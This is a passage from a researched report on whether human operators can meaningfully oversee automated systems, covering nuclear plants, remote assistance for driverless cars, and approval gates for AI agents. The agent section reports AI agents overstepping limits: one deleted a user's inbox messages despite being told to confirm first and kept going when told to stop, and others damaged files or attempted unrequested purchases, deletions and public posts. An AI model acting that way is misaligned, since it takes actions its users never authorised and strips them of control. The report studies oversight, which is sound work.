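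The method also includes safeguards against unrealistically good demonstrations. The experts advised plants not to choose their most recently trained crew, not to let the crew prepare specially, and to start the operators as far away as they might reasonably be. If smoke could seriously affect visibility, the plant shouldn't count on the action. One plant's own evaluation, *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, is 98 pages long and includes photographs of the equipment operators would have to handle.

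Initially, only one crew has to demonstrate the action. By the reasoning behind the 3/n calculation, a single success is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, so most of the assurance must come from the time margin. How much protection a doubled time gives depends on how much crews' times vary. If those times follow a lognormal curve and the demonstrated time is the median, about 1 crew in 3,800 would need more than twice the median time when the spread is 0.2 on the logarithmic scale, rising to 1 in 12 when the spread is 0.5. The factor of two came from expert judgement, not measured failure rates, so it doesn't show which of these rates is closer to the truth.

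For whole control rooms, the NRC's review guide describes a more thorough test in a simulator:

1. The plant's developer chooses scenarios that include fatigue, sudden increases in workload and problems that the written procedures don't fully cover. It must not favour scenarios that are easy to stage or likely to end well.
2. The simulator reproduces the complete control room, including controls that the scenario doesn't require, the background noise and the delay before information appears.
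3. The participants are representative operators, not engineers or instructors. They can't have helped with the design or taken part in earlier evaluations, and the developer can't select them for being especially good.
4. They receive normal training until their performance is stable, but they don't rehearse the test scenarios.
5. The developer sets pass marks for the tests and gives each crew a similar range of scenarios in a varied order. A validation team with no responsibility for the design runs the tests.
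6. People who didn't perform the original analysis check it, and the developer resolves any failed pass mark before it accepts the design. It must also record the limits of the tests.

This procedure addresses several obstacles, including rehearsal, unrepresentative participants and testers who want the system to pass, but it can't remove the statistical one. The guide advises against assigning scenarios to crews at random because that works only with many crews, and it calls for a margin of error because real performance may vary more than test performance. A successful validation is good evidence that trained crews can use the control room, but it can't establish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

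Regulators can also refuse to rely on a person when time is too short. *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994), an American Nuclear Society standard, set minimum times that a plant's design had to give operators before its safety analysis could count on them to act. Any action needed sooner had to be automatic. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019, reaffirmed 2024), also covers how plants validate and track the times they rely on.

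### What cars, drones and weapons lack

The nuclear method depends on conditions that are often missing elsewhere.

| Condition | In a nuclear plant | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time | Often tens of minutes, sometimes hours | Often seconds for a car or an air-defence crew |
| A deadline that engineers can calculate | They model the fire and the reactor's response | A car's deadline changes with speed, weather and other road users |
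| A known group of operators | Trained crews who practise together | Anyone with a licence may drive a private car; drone and weapon crews are easier to define |
| An established response | Written procedures cover most actions | A driver may have to choose between braking and swerving; a weapon's operator may have to judge whether a target is genuine |
| A realistic test site | A simulator can reproduce one control room | No simulator can reproduce every road, flight path or battlefield |
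| No opponent | A fire doesn't try to deceive the crew | An enemy can jam a weapon's link or imitate a harmless target |

Lack of time is the most serious of these differences, since most takeovers in cars last only seconds. The NRC warns that its method may not work when a complicated action has to happen within tens of minutes at most, because the time people take varies too much and little or no margin remains.

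Remote driving and drone operations resemble a nuclear plant more than private cars do. The company running the service knows its operators, trains them and gives them the same workstation every day, so it could build a simulator that matches the real controls very closely. It could also limit the service to streets or flight paths that it has studied. But a remote driver still has only a moment to react when a van pulls out in front of the vehicle.

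Armed forces can train and test specific weapon crews, but a crew that performs well against every deception its instructors have invented may still fall for a new one from the enemy. A test can also miss an accidental combination of faults, such as the broken identification equipment and missing communications link in the Tornado case.

Nuclear plants are becoming less like the ones for which the NRC developed its method. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants*, NRC psychologists Morrow and Hughes Green (2026) write that operators of some advanced reactors may supervise several highly automated units, possibly from another site, and rarely do anything by hand. They expect these operators to have long quiet periods followed by sudden bursts of work, and their skills to fade. Part 53, a rule the NRC finalised in 2026, distinguishes plants that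 need operators to help control an accident from "self-reliant" plants that don't. This classification helps determine how much human factors work the developer has to do, so more effort goes to designs in which a person's response matters.

### Proofs that include a person

Since tests can cover only a sample of cases, engineers also use *formal verification*, which proves mathematically that a system follows a rule. In model checking, a common technique, a program checks every state that a model of the system can reach to see whether any breaks the rule. Tate and colleagues explain that some modern model checkers can handle enormous numbers of states, but that complex and unpredictable systems can still be too large to analyse in a reasonable time.

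To include a person in such a proof, engineers must describe the person mathematically. The simplest way is to set a maximum delay. In the example of the broken-down lorry, the car had to start braking within 5.5 seconds, and its own steps took one of them. An engineer can therefore prove the following:

If the driver presses the brake within 4.5 seconds of the alert, the car stops in time.

The proof covers every possible delay up to 4.5 seconds, which no number of trials could do. But it doesn't show that drivers will respond within that time. With a median takeover time of 2.5 seconds and a spread of 0.5, 12% of drivers would take longer than 4.5 seconds, and the proof, though still correct, wouldn't apply to them.

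The calculation still helps a designer estimate how much each improvement to the machine would help before testing drivers in a simulator. For example, if better sensors detected the lorry at 300 metres instead of 200, the driver would have about eight seconds to respond, and only about 1 driver in 100 would take too long.

The second way is to give the model a set of possible human actions and let the checker try them in every order. This can reveal mistakes that a maximum delay would hide. For example, a car might start to brake for the lorry by itself, and the startled driver might grab the wheel. The software treats this as a takeover and releases the brakes, but the driver thinks the car is still braking. A model checker would find this sequence if the set of actions included grabbing the wheel, but it would report the design as safe if the engineer had allowed the driver only to brake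 or do nothing.

The number of possible action sequences grows quickly with time. A driver who can do one of five things every half second has almost two million possible sequences in 4.5 seconds. Model checkers merge sequences that lead to the same state, which often keeps the number manageable.

Choosing which driver actions to include is harder. Alexander and colleagues point out that people under pressure will improvise and step outside their assigned roles, so a short list will leave out things that real drivers do. But if the engineer includes everything a driver could physically do, the checker will find that the driver can accelerate into the lorry, and no car that always obeys its driver can pass. The engineer therefore has to exclude some actions as unreasonable, and the proof holds only if drivers never take them.

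Probabilities can replace these strict limits. In *probabilistic model checking*, the engineer enters how likely each delay or action is, and a program calculates the chance of a crash. In *statistical model checking*, a computer simulates the system many times and counts the failures. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to within about 10% of its value takes roughly 384,000 runs. A computer may manage that easily, but the engineer chooses the curve that sets the simulated drivers' delays. If the engineer raises the curve's spread from 0.5 to 0.7, the share of drivers who miss the 4.5-second limit rises from 12% to 20%. More runs would make either figure more precise but wouldn't show which curve describes real drivers.

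Alexander and colleagues warn that neither model checking nor simulation can guarantee that a model matches reality, and that attractive graphics can make a poor model look convincing. Formal verification can still make the remaining experiment much simpler. Researchers can test whether drivers respond within 4.5 seconds and avoid the excluded actions, instead of testing the whole car in every possible situation. But to show that fewer than 1 driver in 1,000 fails, they would still have to surprise about 3,000 people.

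## Who can check the requirements once a system is in use?

Once a system is in service, operators face real surprises at work, so nobody has to stage them. A large fleet could produce 3,000 within days. But the records of how operators respond belong to the company that runs the service. Outsiders can check only what the company publishes, what a regulator requires it to report, and what investigators collect after something has gone wrong.

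### Six records

To check whether a qualified person was present and answered in time, an inspector would need six kinds of record.

| Record | What an inspector could check with it |
|---|---|
| Who was on duty, and with what training | Whether the person who answered was qualified for that kind of request |
| How many systems each person covered | Whether someone was free to act |
| When the system asked for help and when the answer arrived | The full response time, including any wait in a queue |
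| The latency of the link during the session | How old the operator's picture was |
| What the operator saw and heard | Whether a competent person could have answered correctly |
| What the system did next, and the outcome | Whether the system followed the answer, and whether that was safe |

The clocks in the vehicle and the control room must also agree, because one-way latency is the arrival time on one clock minus the sending time on the other. If the clocks are 0.2 seconds apart, a true delay of 0.25 seconds appears as 0.05 or 0.45 seconds, depending on which clock is ahead.

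Companies already keep many of the records needed for these checks. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the driverless truck company Aurora starts recording as soon as a remote assistant opens the software, and links the recording to that person's user ID. Of two robotaxi companies, May Mobility records its assistants' screens but doesn't keep the vehicle's raw data after a session, and Zoox logs everything its assistants enter. A log of entries alone would show that an assistant cleared a car to pass a school bus, as happened in Austin, but not whether the bus's signals were visible on the screen.

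### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026, US senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about remote assistance to seven developers of automated vehicles. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports what his staff learned from the replies and later correspondence.

| Company | Where the assistants work | Driver's licence | One-way latency | Can staff move the vehicle directly? |
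|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | US, except a few people with a physical disability | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | US | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US, held for three years | Not given | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph |
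| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Philippine for the half of the staff who work there | 150 ms from US centres, 250 ms from abroad | Only to nudge a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph; never used outside training |
| Zoox | United States | US | 333 ms at worst | No |

Markey's staff criticise Waymo for employing assistants without a US driving licence. Waymo replied that its Philippine staff have clean driving records, speak English at upper-intermediate level or better, and learn the road rules of the places they serve. It also retrains all its assistants every six months. A US licence would show that an assistant had once passed an American driving test, but the assistant who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was working in Michigan.

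The latency figures are of limited use because the companies that gave them mostly reported how long a signal spends in transit. Markey had asked how long it takes for a person to begin helping after a vehicle requests it, and for the vehicle to act after the person's input. Only Waymo addressed the whole response, which it said takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The extra 100 milliseconds of latency from the Philippines is small by comparison. Markey's office acknowledges that nobody has established what latency is dangerous for remote assistance.

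Three questions went largely unanswered:

- **How often do vehicles ask for help, and how often does the answer change what they do?** All seven companies declined to say. Motional came closest. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, but without the total number, these shares don't show whether its cars need less help.
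- **In which crashes or near misses did remote assistance play a part?** Motional said there had been none. May Mobility and Zoox pointed to their federal crash reports, and Tesla skipped the question. Waymo called the information confidential, five weeks after its car had passed the school bus in Austin.
- **What are the internal rules, including the number of vehicles per assistant?** Nobody supplied a ratio or a copy of the rules.

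Waymo has disclosed that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles that makes over 400,000 paid trips a week. Seventy people around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, or at most 106 seconds per trip. If a typical exchange takes ten seconds, these figures are consistent with cars getting help ten times per trip or once in a hundred trips.

The replies give more detail about working conditions. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's work less than eight hours and must take ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Both companies have a fatigue policy, but neither published anything showing whether assistants' answers get worse towards the end of a shift.

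### Bot Auto's decision

On 27 August 2026, Bot Auto, a driverless trucking company in Houston that was not part of Markey's inquiry, announced that it would use only remote assistants based in the United States. Its assistants already worked there, so the commitment keeps existing jobs in the country, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*.

Guthrie (2026), in *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations*, quotes Bot Auto's reasons for using assistants based in the US: language fluency, familiarity with US traffic law and emergency protocol, and reliable connections for emergency crews. The company's policy chief added that the supply chain must be resilient. The assistants talk to police officers and firefighters at the roadside, switch on hazard lights, and help shut a truck down when an officer asks,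 but they don't drive.

For that job, the language argument is good, since an officer on a noisy motorway needs to make herself understood the first time. The argument about connections is weaker, because Waymo reports the same latency from two US centres more than 1,000 miles apart and says the route through the network matters much more than distance. A promise about location is also easy to verify, which may be part of its appeal. Bot Auto could support the rest of its case by publishing how quickly its assistants answer and how often an officer has to call again.

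### What regulators can demand

California has the most detailed rules. The state DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets conditions for companies that want to deploy automated vehicles. Since 1 July 2026, these conditions have included response times for emergencies involving lighter driverless vehicles. At the federal level, companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

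| Rule or action | What it demands | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| California: calls from emergency crews | Staff with "situational awareness" must answer within 30 seconds, by telephone or through the vehicle's voice link | The operator's speed, but not their understanding |
| California: emergency zones | The company must order its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official's message | The company's speed in giving the order, not how soon the cars are gone |
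| California: communication link | The company must monitor the link continuously and describe its back-ups | The link, as the company describes it |
| California: data reports | System failures, immobilised vehicles, hard braking, collisions and miles driven | The result |
| California: data recorder | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision, kept for three years | The vehicle's part in the result |
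| California: police notices | The company must respond within 72 hours to an alleged traffic violation | The result |
| Federal crash reports | An account of each reportable crash | The result, and sometimes the remote operator's part in it |
| NHTSA's warning of July 2026 | Developers must stop their vehicles from obstructing emergency crews | The result |

The 30-second rule comes closest to testing an operator's presence. A telephone log can prove that somebody picked up after 12 seconds, but an inspector would have to listen to the call to check whether that person knew where the vehicle was and what it was doing.

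The data recorder would not have helped much in Austin. There was no collision, so it was not required to save the data, and the rule covers the vehicle's sensors, not the assistant's screen. The police notices that Inside Global Tech describes would record a car illegally passing a school bus in California if an officer saw it, but they would not by themselves show whether a person had told the car to go.

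Federal crash reports can show that a remote operator was involved. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that one of four crashes Tesla added to its filings is classified as a remote operator collision. Waymo and Zoox say they don't ask NHTSA to keep their crash descriptions confidential, and Waymo notes that some other companies do. But crash reports leave out mistakes that didn't lead to a crash.

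The gap in the data has been known since at least 2017, when the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define what automated vehicles must record, including who or what was in control and how often and for how long they acted. In 2026, the NTSB closed that recommendation as "Unacceptable Action" and replaced it with a new one.

NHTSA (2026) warned developers on 8 July 2026 that driverless vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. It rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare, called the failures a "functional insufficiency", and summoned the developers to meetings by the end of the month.

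The letter covers only the vehicles' behaviour and doesn't mention remote staff. But a car could block an ambulance because it failed to recognise the siren, because its request for help was waiting in a queue, or because a remote assistant told it to stay put. A count of blocked ambulances doesn't show which of these happened, and each needs a different fix: better software for the first, more staff for the second, and better training or displays for the third.

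Markey (2026) urged NHTSA in March to investigate remote assistance itself. It has since begun work on performance standards and its first major safety guidance for developers since 2017, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. In Congress, Representative Kevin Mullin has proposed national standards to keep automated vehicles out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

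### What a log can't show

Even an inspector with all six records could not tell from the log whether an assistant who pressed "approve" after four seconds had studied the scene or pressed the button out of habit.

A high rate of correct answers doesn't show that an assistant is catching unsafe proposals either. Suppose cars propose 1,000 manoeuvres and 20 of them are unsafe. An assistant who approves everything is right 98% of the time. A careful one who catches 15 of the 20 but also rejects ten safe proposals is right 98.5% of the time. Their accuracy is nearly the same, but the first adds nothing to safety and is probably faster. Waymo measures its assistants by correctness and handling time. To identify those who approve everything out of habit, it would have to look separately at the proposals they should have rejected.

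Average response times can also mislead if they count only the answers assistants deliver. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an assistant answers. For example, assistants might need five seconds to answer half of all requests and 60 seconds to answer the other half. If the cars resolve all the slow ones themselves after 20 seconds, the delivered answers take five seconds on average, while the average for all requests would have been 32.5 seconds. The five-second average leaves out the slowest responses, including those that would have come too late if the car had needed them.

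Crash records also don't show how close a successful intervention came to failing. An operator may stop a vehicle with five seconds to spare or a fifth of a second, and either is recorded as an event without a crash. Engineers can replay the sensor data to estimate the margin, but they have to assume what other road users would have done. Similarly, when a car rejects an assistant's dangerous suggestion, the outcome is safe and the mistake is easy to overlook. All seven companies told Markey that their vehicles would reject such suggestions. Counting how many mistaken suggestions the vehicles rejected and how many they accepted would test that claim far better than the absence of crashes.

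### Secrets and auditors

Waymo argues in its reply that figures on requests would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and growth plans. It also considers the raw number of requests uninformative, since the cars resolve most of them on their own. May Mobility says that companies count sessions differently, so comparisons could be misleading. Nuro is concerned about security and privacy.

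Each of these arguments has some merit. Publication could also do harm if it shamed companies into building cars that request help less often than they should. But May Mobility's objection is a reason to adopt a common definition, and Nuro's applies far more to network designs and video than to a table of response times. Waymo's concern about competitors is most convincing for detailed figures by city and hour, since a quarterly total would reveal much less.

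An independent auditor could examine the details without publishing them. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance, spending several days at one of its centres. Waymo says the auditors confirmed that it follows the industry's best practice, and that it knew of no other company that had undergone such an audit. An audit is better evidence than a company's own assurance. However, the best-practice standard came from an industry consortium in which Aurora, by its own account, led the work on the subject. Waymo's letter also gives no error rate or response time from the audit, and assistants can answer too late even when a company follows good procedures.

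Without published figures or a more thorough audit, outsiders have to rely on leaks and lawsuits. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Javier Medrano, a former manager in Tesla's testing programme, has accused the company of severe understaffing as part of a wrongful-termination suit in Houston. Nobody outside Tesla can currently check the allegation against staffing numbers.

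### Four figures

Four figures, published every quarter under common definitions, would probably be enough to test the companies' main claims about remote assistance:

1. The number of requests per 1,000 driverless miles, including those the vehicle resolved by itself. This would test the claim that vehicles rarely depend on people.
2. The share of requests still open after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, both overall and in the busiest hour. This would test the claim that help arrives within seconds, and an event like the San Francisco power cut would stand out.
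3. The number of vehicles in service and of certified assistants on duty in that same hour.
4. The share of wrong answers in a random sample, with wrong approvals and wrong refusals listed separately, and the number of wrong answers that the vehicle followed.

The list leaves out latency because response time already includes it. Tesla would have to add latency because its staff can drive the cars remotely.

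The fourth figure takes the most work, but much less than a test before deployment. If only one Waymo trip in 20 led to an answer from an assistant, there would be 20,000 answers a week. Reviewers could check 3,000 of them at random. If none was wrong, that would be enough to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000. The assistants wouldn't know which answers the reviewers would pick, so they would have no reason to behave differently. Rare situations need a separate sample, because if one request in 1,000 involves a school bus, a random 3,000 would include about three.

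The reviewers should also see more than the assistant did, such as the car's full sensor data and what happened in the following minute. Otherwise, whatever misled the assistant could mislead them too. Someone outside the company should draw the sample, since a company that picks its own sessions can leave out the embarrassing ones.

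## Do the requirements work for AI agents that act in software?

Approving a machine's next step is also becoming a routine part of office work. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as writing and running code, sending messages or spending money. Before some of these steps, the agent stops and shows its user a request for approval. If the user refuses, the step shouldn't happen, which makes the user a gate in Baum and Laux's terms.

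Requiring an operator's approval works only if the software can block an action until the operator gives it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher at Meta told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Few users could be better qualified, and she noticed while it was happening. But her instruction was only text for the agent to interpret, and nothing in the software blocked the deletions until she approved them.

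Coding agents usually do have such a barrier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, waited by default for approval before running commands or changing files. For agents like this, the two requirements become whether the particular user can judge the step and whether the request arrives early enough for a refusal to matter.

### Can the user judge the step?

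Nobody needs a licence to supervise an agent, and someone who has never programmed can approve a change to a company's database. Experts can struggle too, because the agent's request for approval often leaves out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports had both problems). For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not what the script will do. These reports don't measure how often approval fails, because few people write one when nothing goes wrong.

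Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to check its actions more carefully than other developers do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as reading passwords or running destructive commands. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Of the rest, 67% did, and the difference was not significant.

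Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%, against 43% of the others). Most of the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems approved without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types. The answers are self-reported and the sample isn't representative, but they give an employer little reason to expect careful approvals from people picked for their code reviews or security awareness.

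Developers who habitually inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without checking them, perhaps because they were used to looking at something concrete.

### When does a refusal come too late?

A coding agent can usually wait all night for an answer, whereas a car on a motorway keeps moving while its driver thinks. Delays of a few seconds, the main concern of takeover research, therefore hardly matter for coding agents. The pressure comes from the user's impatience. One developer interviewed by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster.

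People hurry because studying every request would take too long. Participants in Yan's experiment, described below, spent about eight seconds on each decision. At that speed, 200 requests a day take 27 minutes. At a minute each, they would take three hours and 20 minutes, and the user might as well do much of the work by hand. If the user is willing to spend only a fixed amount of time a day on requests, an agent that asks more often gets less thought each time.

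An agent must still ask before it does anything that nobody can undo, but a request can meet that deadline and still be badly timed. Suppose an agent is moving 4,000 photos to a new drive. It copies them, checks the copies and an hour later requests permission to delete the originals. The deletion is safe only if the copying worked, which the user can't tell from the delete command. The user needs to see the result of the copying at that point, such as a count of the files on both drives. Asking once at the start wouldn't solve this, because the user would see the whole plan but have to approve the deletion before anyone knew whether the copies were complete.

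### How often people approve, interrupt or stop being asked

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before starting work. People may find a plan easier to judge because it is written in ordinary language and appears once. Many rejections, though, probably happen because the user wanted something different, not because the plan was dangerous.

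Many users have stopped answering approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approval switched off, and by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some commands in advance.

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that this share exceeds 40% by 750 sessions, while interruptions rise from about 5% to 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). This looks like a move from approving each step (in the loop) to watching and stepping in when needed (on the loop). More interruptions don't prove better supervision, though, because users who no longer get approval requests can only object by interrupting.

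The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, so the most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* notes that manual approval was the default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may only reflect people finding the setting they already preferred.

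Developers' own accounts are consistent with this evidence. Of 107 practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues about permission requests, 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. Three quarters said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If these reports are accurate, developers could approve most requests and still judge the few that matter well, but testing this would require showing them a dangerous request.

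### Thirteen per cent of dangerous commands

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automatic checker, a separate AI model that reviews commands, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%.

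With a sample this large, chance could shift the human result by only about two percentage points. The bigger doubt is whether the testers behaved like ordinary users. They weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, which could have made them careless, although people who know they are being evaluated may also try harder. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make the automatic checker the default. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

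Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop resembles the vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose at random when the command appeared. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed the dangerous command, because about five out of six missed it early in the session.

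### Seven things nobody asked for

An independent experiment had less discouraging results. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Of the 18 actions it attempted, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and seven went beyond them. Thirty-four participants had to approve every action. Another 35 first set their own rules for reading private information, spending, sending and deleting, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The other 44 saw only the requests that an AI model had passed on to them.

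| Action beyond the task | Approved when every action needed approval | Approved when the user's own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
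| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |

People who had to approve every action allowed 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the unnecessary ones, so they were clearly distinguishing between the two. The 40% overstates their mistakes because it includes a call to the airport, which many travellers would welcome. Without that call, the figure falls to 32%. But a third of the approvers let the assistant permanently delete a file they hadn't asked it to touch.

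Writing rules in advance made things worse, if anything. Participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the extra actions when asked. Yan can't explain why they were so lenient. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because some members of the second group joined after random assignment ended and they saw only the actions that their rules sent back to them. Participants in all the groups reported feeling highly in control, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence of actual protection.

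Yan's participants refused 60% of the unwanted actions, while Anthropic's testers refused under 14% of the dangerous commands. The tasks differ in many ways, most obviously in what people saw. Yan described each action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved, whereas the testers saw a command. If wording explains much of the gap, an ordinary user who sees a readable request may be better qualified in practice than a professional who sees an obscure one. Nobody has yet tested this by giving the same people the same dangerous action in both forms.

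### Is there a loop at all?

Wilson and colleagues object to the phrase "human in the loop" for systems that make decisions because these systems lack the feedback of a control loop, where the result of one correction guides the next. For example, a system that screens job applicants gathers information from many places and produces a result, and a recruiter who wrongly approves a rejection may never learn of the mistake.

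Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", after greenwashing, for calling a system "human in the loop" to make it look safe without explaining what the human does. The law can encourage this. Some protections in the EU's data protection regulation apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", which gives companies a reason to put a person somewhere in the process. Wilson and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and others of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone, with the losses occurring in decision tasks.

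The argument fits agents only in part. A coding agent reads the output of each command before choosing its next step, and a refusal changes what it does next, so there is a return path of sorts. That path fails when a step is irreversible, because no later correction can bring back a permanently deleted file. But an approval gate doesn't need a return path. Whatever the arrangement is called, approval gives the user real control over that step if they can see what it will do, have time to think about it, and can refuse it with the software enforcing the refusal.

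Wilson and colleagues come close to this when they propose asking what people can see, when they can intervene and whether their intervention has any effect. The researcher with the inbox had no effective way to refuse, while Anthropic's testers had one but probably lacked the information they needed to use it.

The review by Vaccaro and others is also weaker evidence against a veto than against joint decisions, because someone who can only refuse may block useful work but can't make the agent do anything worse than it would have done alone. How much a veto adds depends on what other checks are in place. In Anthropic's test, requiring approval from both a tester and the automatic checker would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the checker alone.

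### What governments ask of approvers

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published unusually detailed guidance for organisations that use agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It revised the framework four months after the first version.

| Topic | January 2026 | Added in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that need approval | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and any the user chooses | Nothing new |
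| The request | Short and in context | The risk involved; a written reason from the approver for high-risk actions |
| Competence | Training to recognise common failures | Enough expertise in the field to evaluate the action |
| Time and attention | Regular audits of whether oversight works | Tracking how long approvers take and how often they refuse |
| Nobody available | Urgent alerts may pause the agent until someone reviews them | Refusal by default |

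The May version covers both of Firlej and Taeihagh's requirements. Refusal by default suits agents because most of them can wait. But neither version sets a competence test, a minimum level of experience or a response time in seconds, and neither does the EU AI Act's requirement of "necessary competence". Inside Global Tech reports that the French, British and Spanish data protection authorities have also commented on agents.

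The indicators IMDA recommends need careful interpretation. A low refusal rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, as IMDA warns, but it can also result from accurate review when few requests are dangerous. Suppose that ten of 10,000 requests are dangerous. Claude Code's users, who refuse 3% of requests, would refuse 300, but if they did no better than Anthropic's testers, they would catch only one or two of the dangerous ones. An approver who refused all ten dangerous requests and no others would have a refusal rate of only 0.1%, and would therefore appear more careless than those users.

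IMDA cites CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, as an example of readable requests. Before the user decides, CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, including their side effects. This makes obscure commands easier to understand, but the explanation appears to come from the same system that proposes the command. If the system is wrong about what the command does, the user gets a clear but wrong explanation, and has no more independent information than the Patriot crew had about the Tornado. CodeBuddy's approvals also vary in how long they last. Permission to edit files expires with the session, while permission to run a shell command can hold for the whole project. A log might therefore show a command as approved by the user, even though they gave that permission weeks earlier for a different purpose.

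## What could replace a requirement that cannot be verified?

Under Singapore's guidance, an AI agent should treat silence as a refusal. A tester can check this easily by leaving a request unanswered and seeing whether the agent goes ahead. It is much harder to prove that an approver will judge requests well and in time, especially for cars and weapons, whose operators may have only seconds to respond. A regulator who can't get that proof has four options.

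| Option | What the rule would require | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | A qualified person steers the machine or approves each action | Credentials, and whether the machine stays put without the person's input |
| Operator with a fallback | A person answers requests, and the machine makes itself safe if nobody does | What the machine does when nobody answers |
| Design and testing | The machine passes reviews and tests before use, with no operator required | Test results for that version |
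| Results | The company keeps harm below a limit and chooses its own staffing | Crashes, injuries and miles driven |

### Keeping a person in direct control

Elish (2019) points out in *Moral Crumple Zones* that nobody can program an automated system for every future event, and that most accidents involve unforeseen circumstances. A person can recognise that a situation is new and improvise. Someone who steers all the time also stays in practice and knows what the machine is doing. It is also easier to prove that an operator is present, since a car that moves only while someone steers it can't keep going when the operator is absent.

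Direct control also makes clear who is responsible. Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to" the aircraft's operation. The pilot can refuse to take off, and everyone knows whose decision it was. When designers, managers and suppliers share the responsibility, each can blame the others.

### Blame without control

An operator who is responsible for a system without controlling it is in a much worse position. Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, because they protect the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

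Soon after the Tempe crash, before federal investigators had described the car's failures, the city's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. News reports on Air France Flight 447 focused on the pilots, although the aircraft still had the old airspeed sensors, which Airbus knew could ice up and had begun to replace.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer after investigators had spent months on the causes. The operator of Uber's self-driving car in Tempe, who was watching television, deserved some of the blame, but so did Uber for its design and poor oversight.

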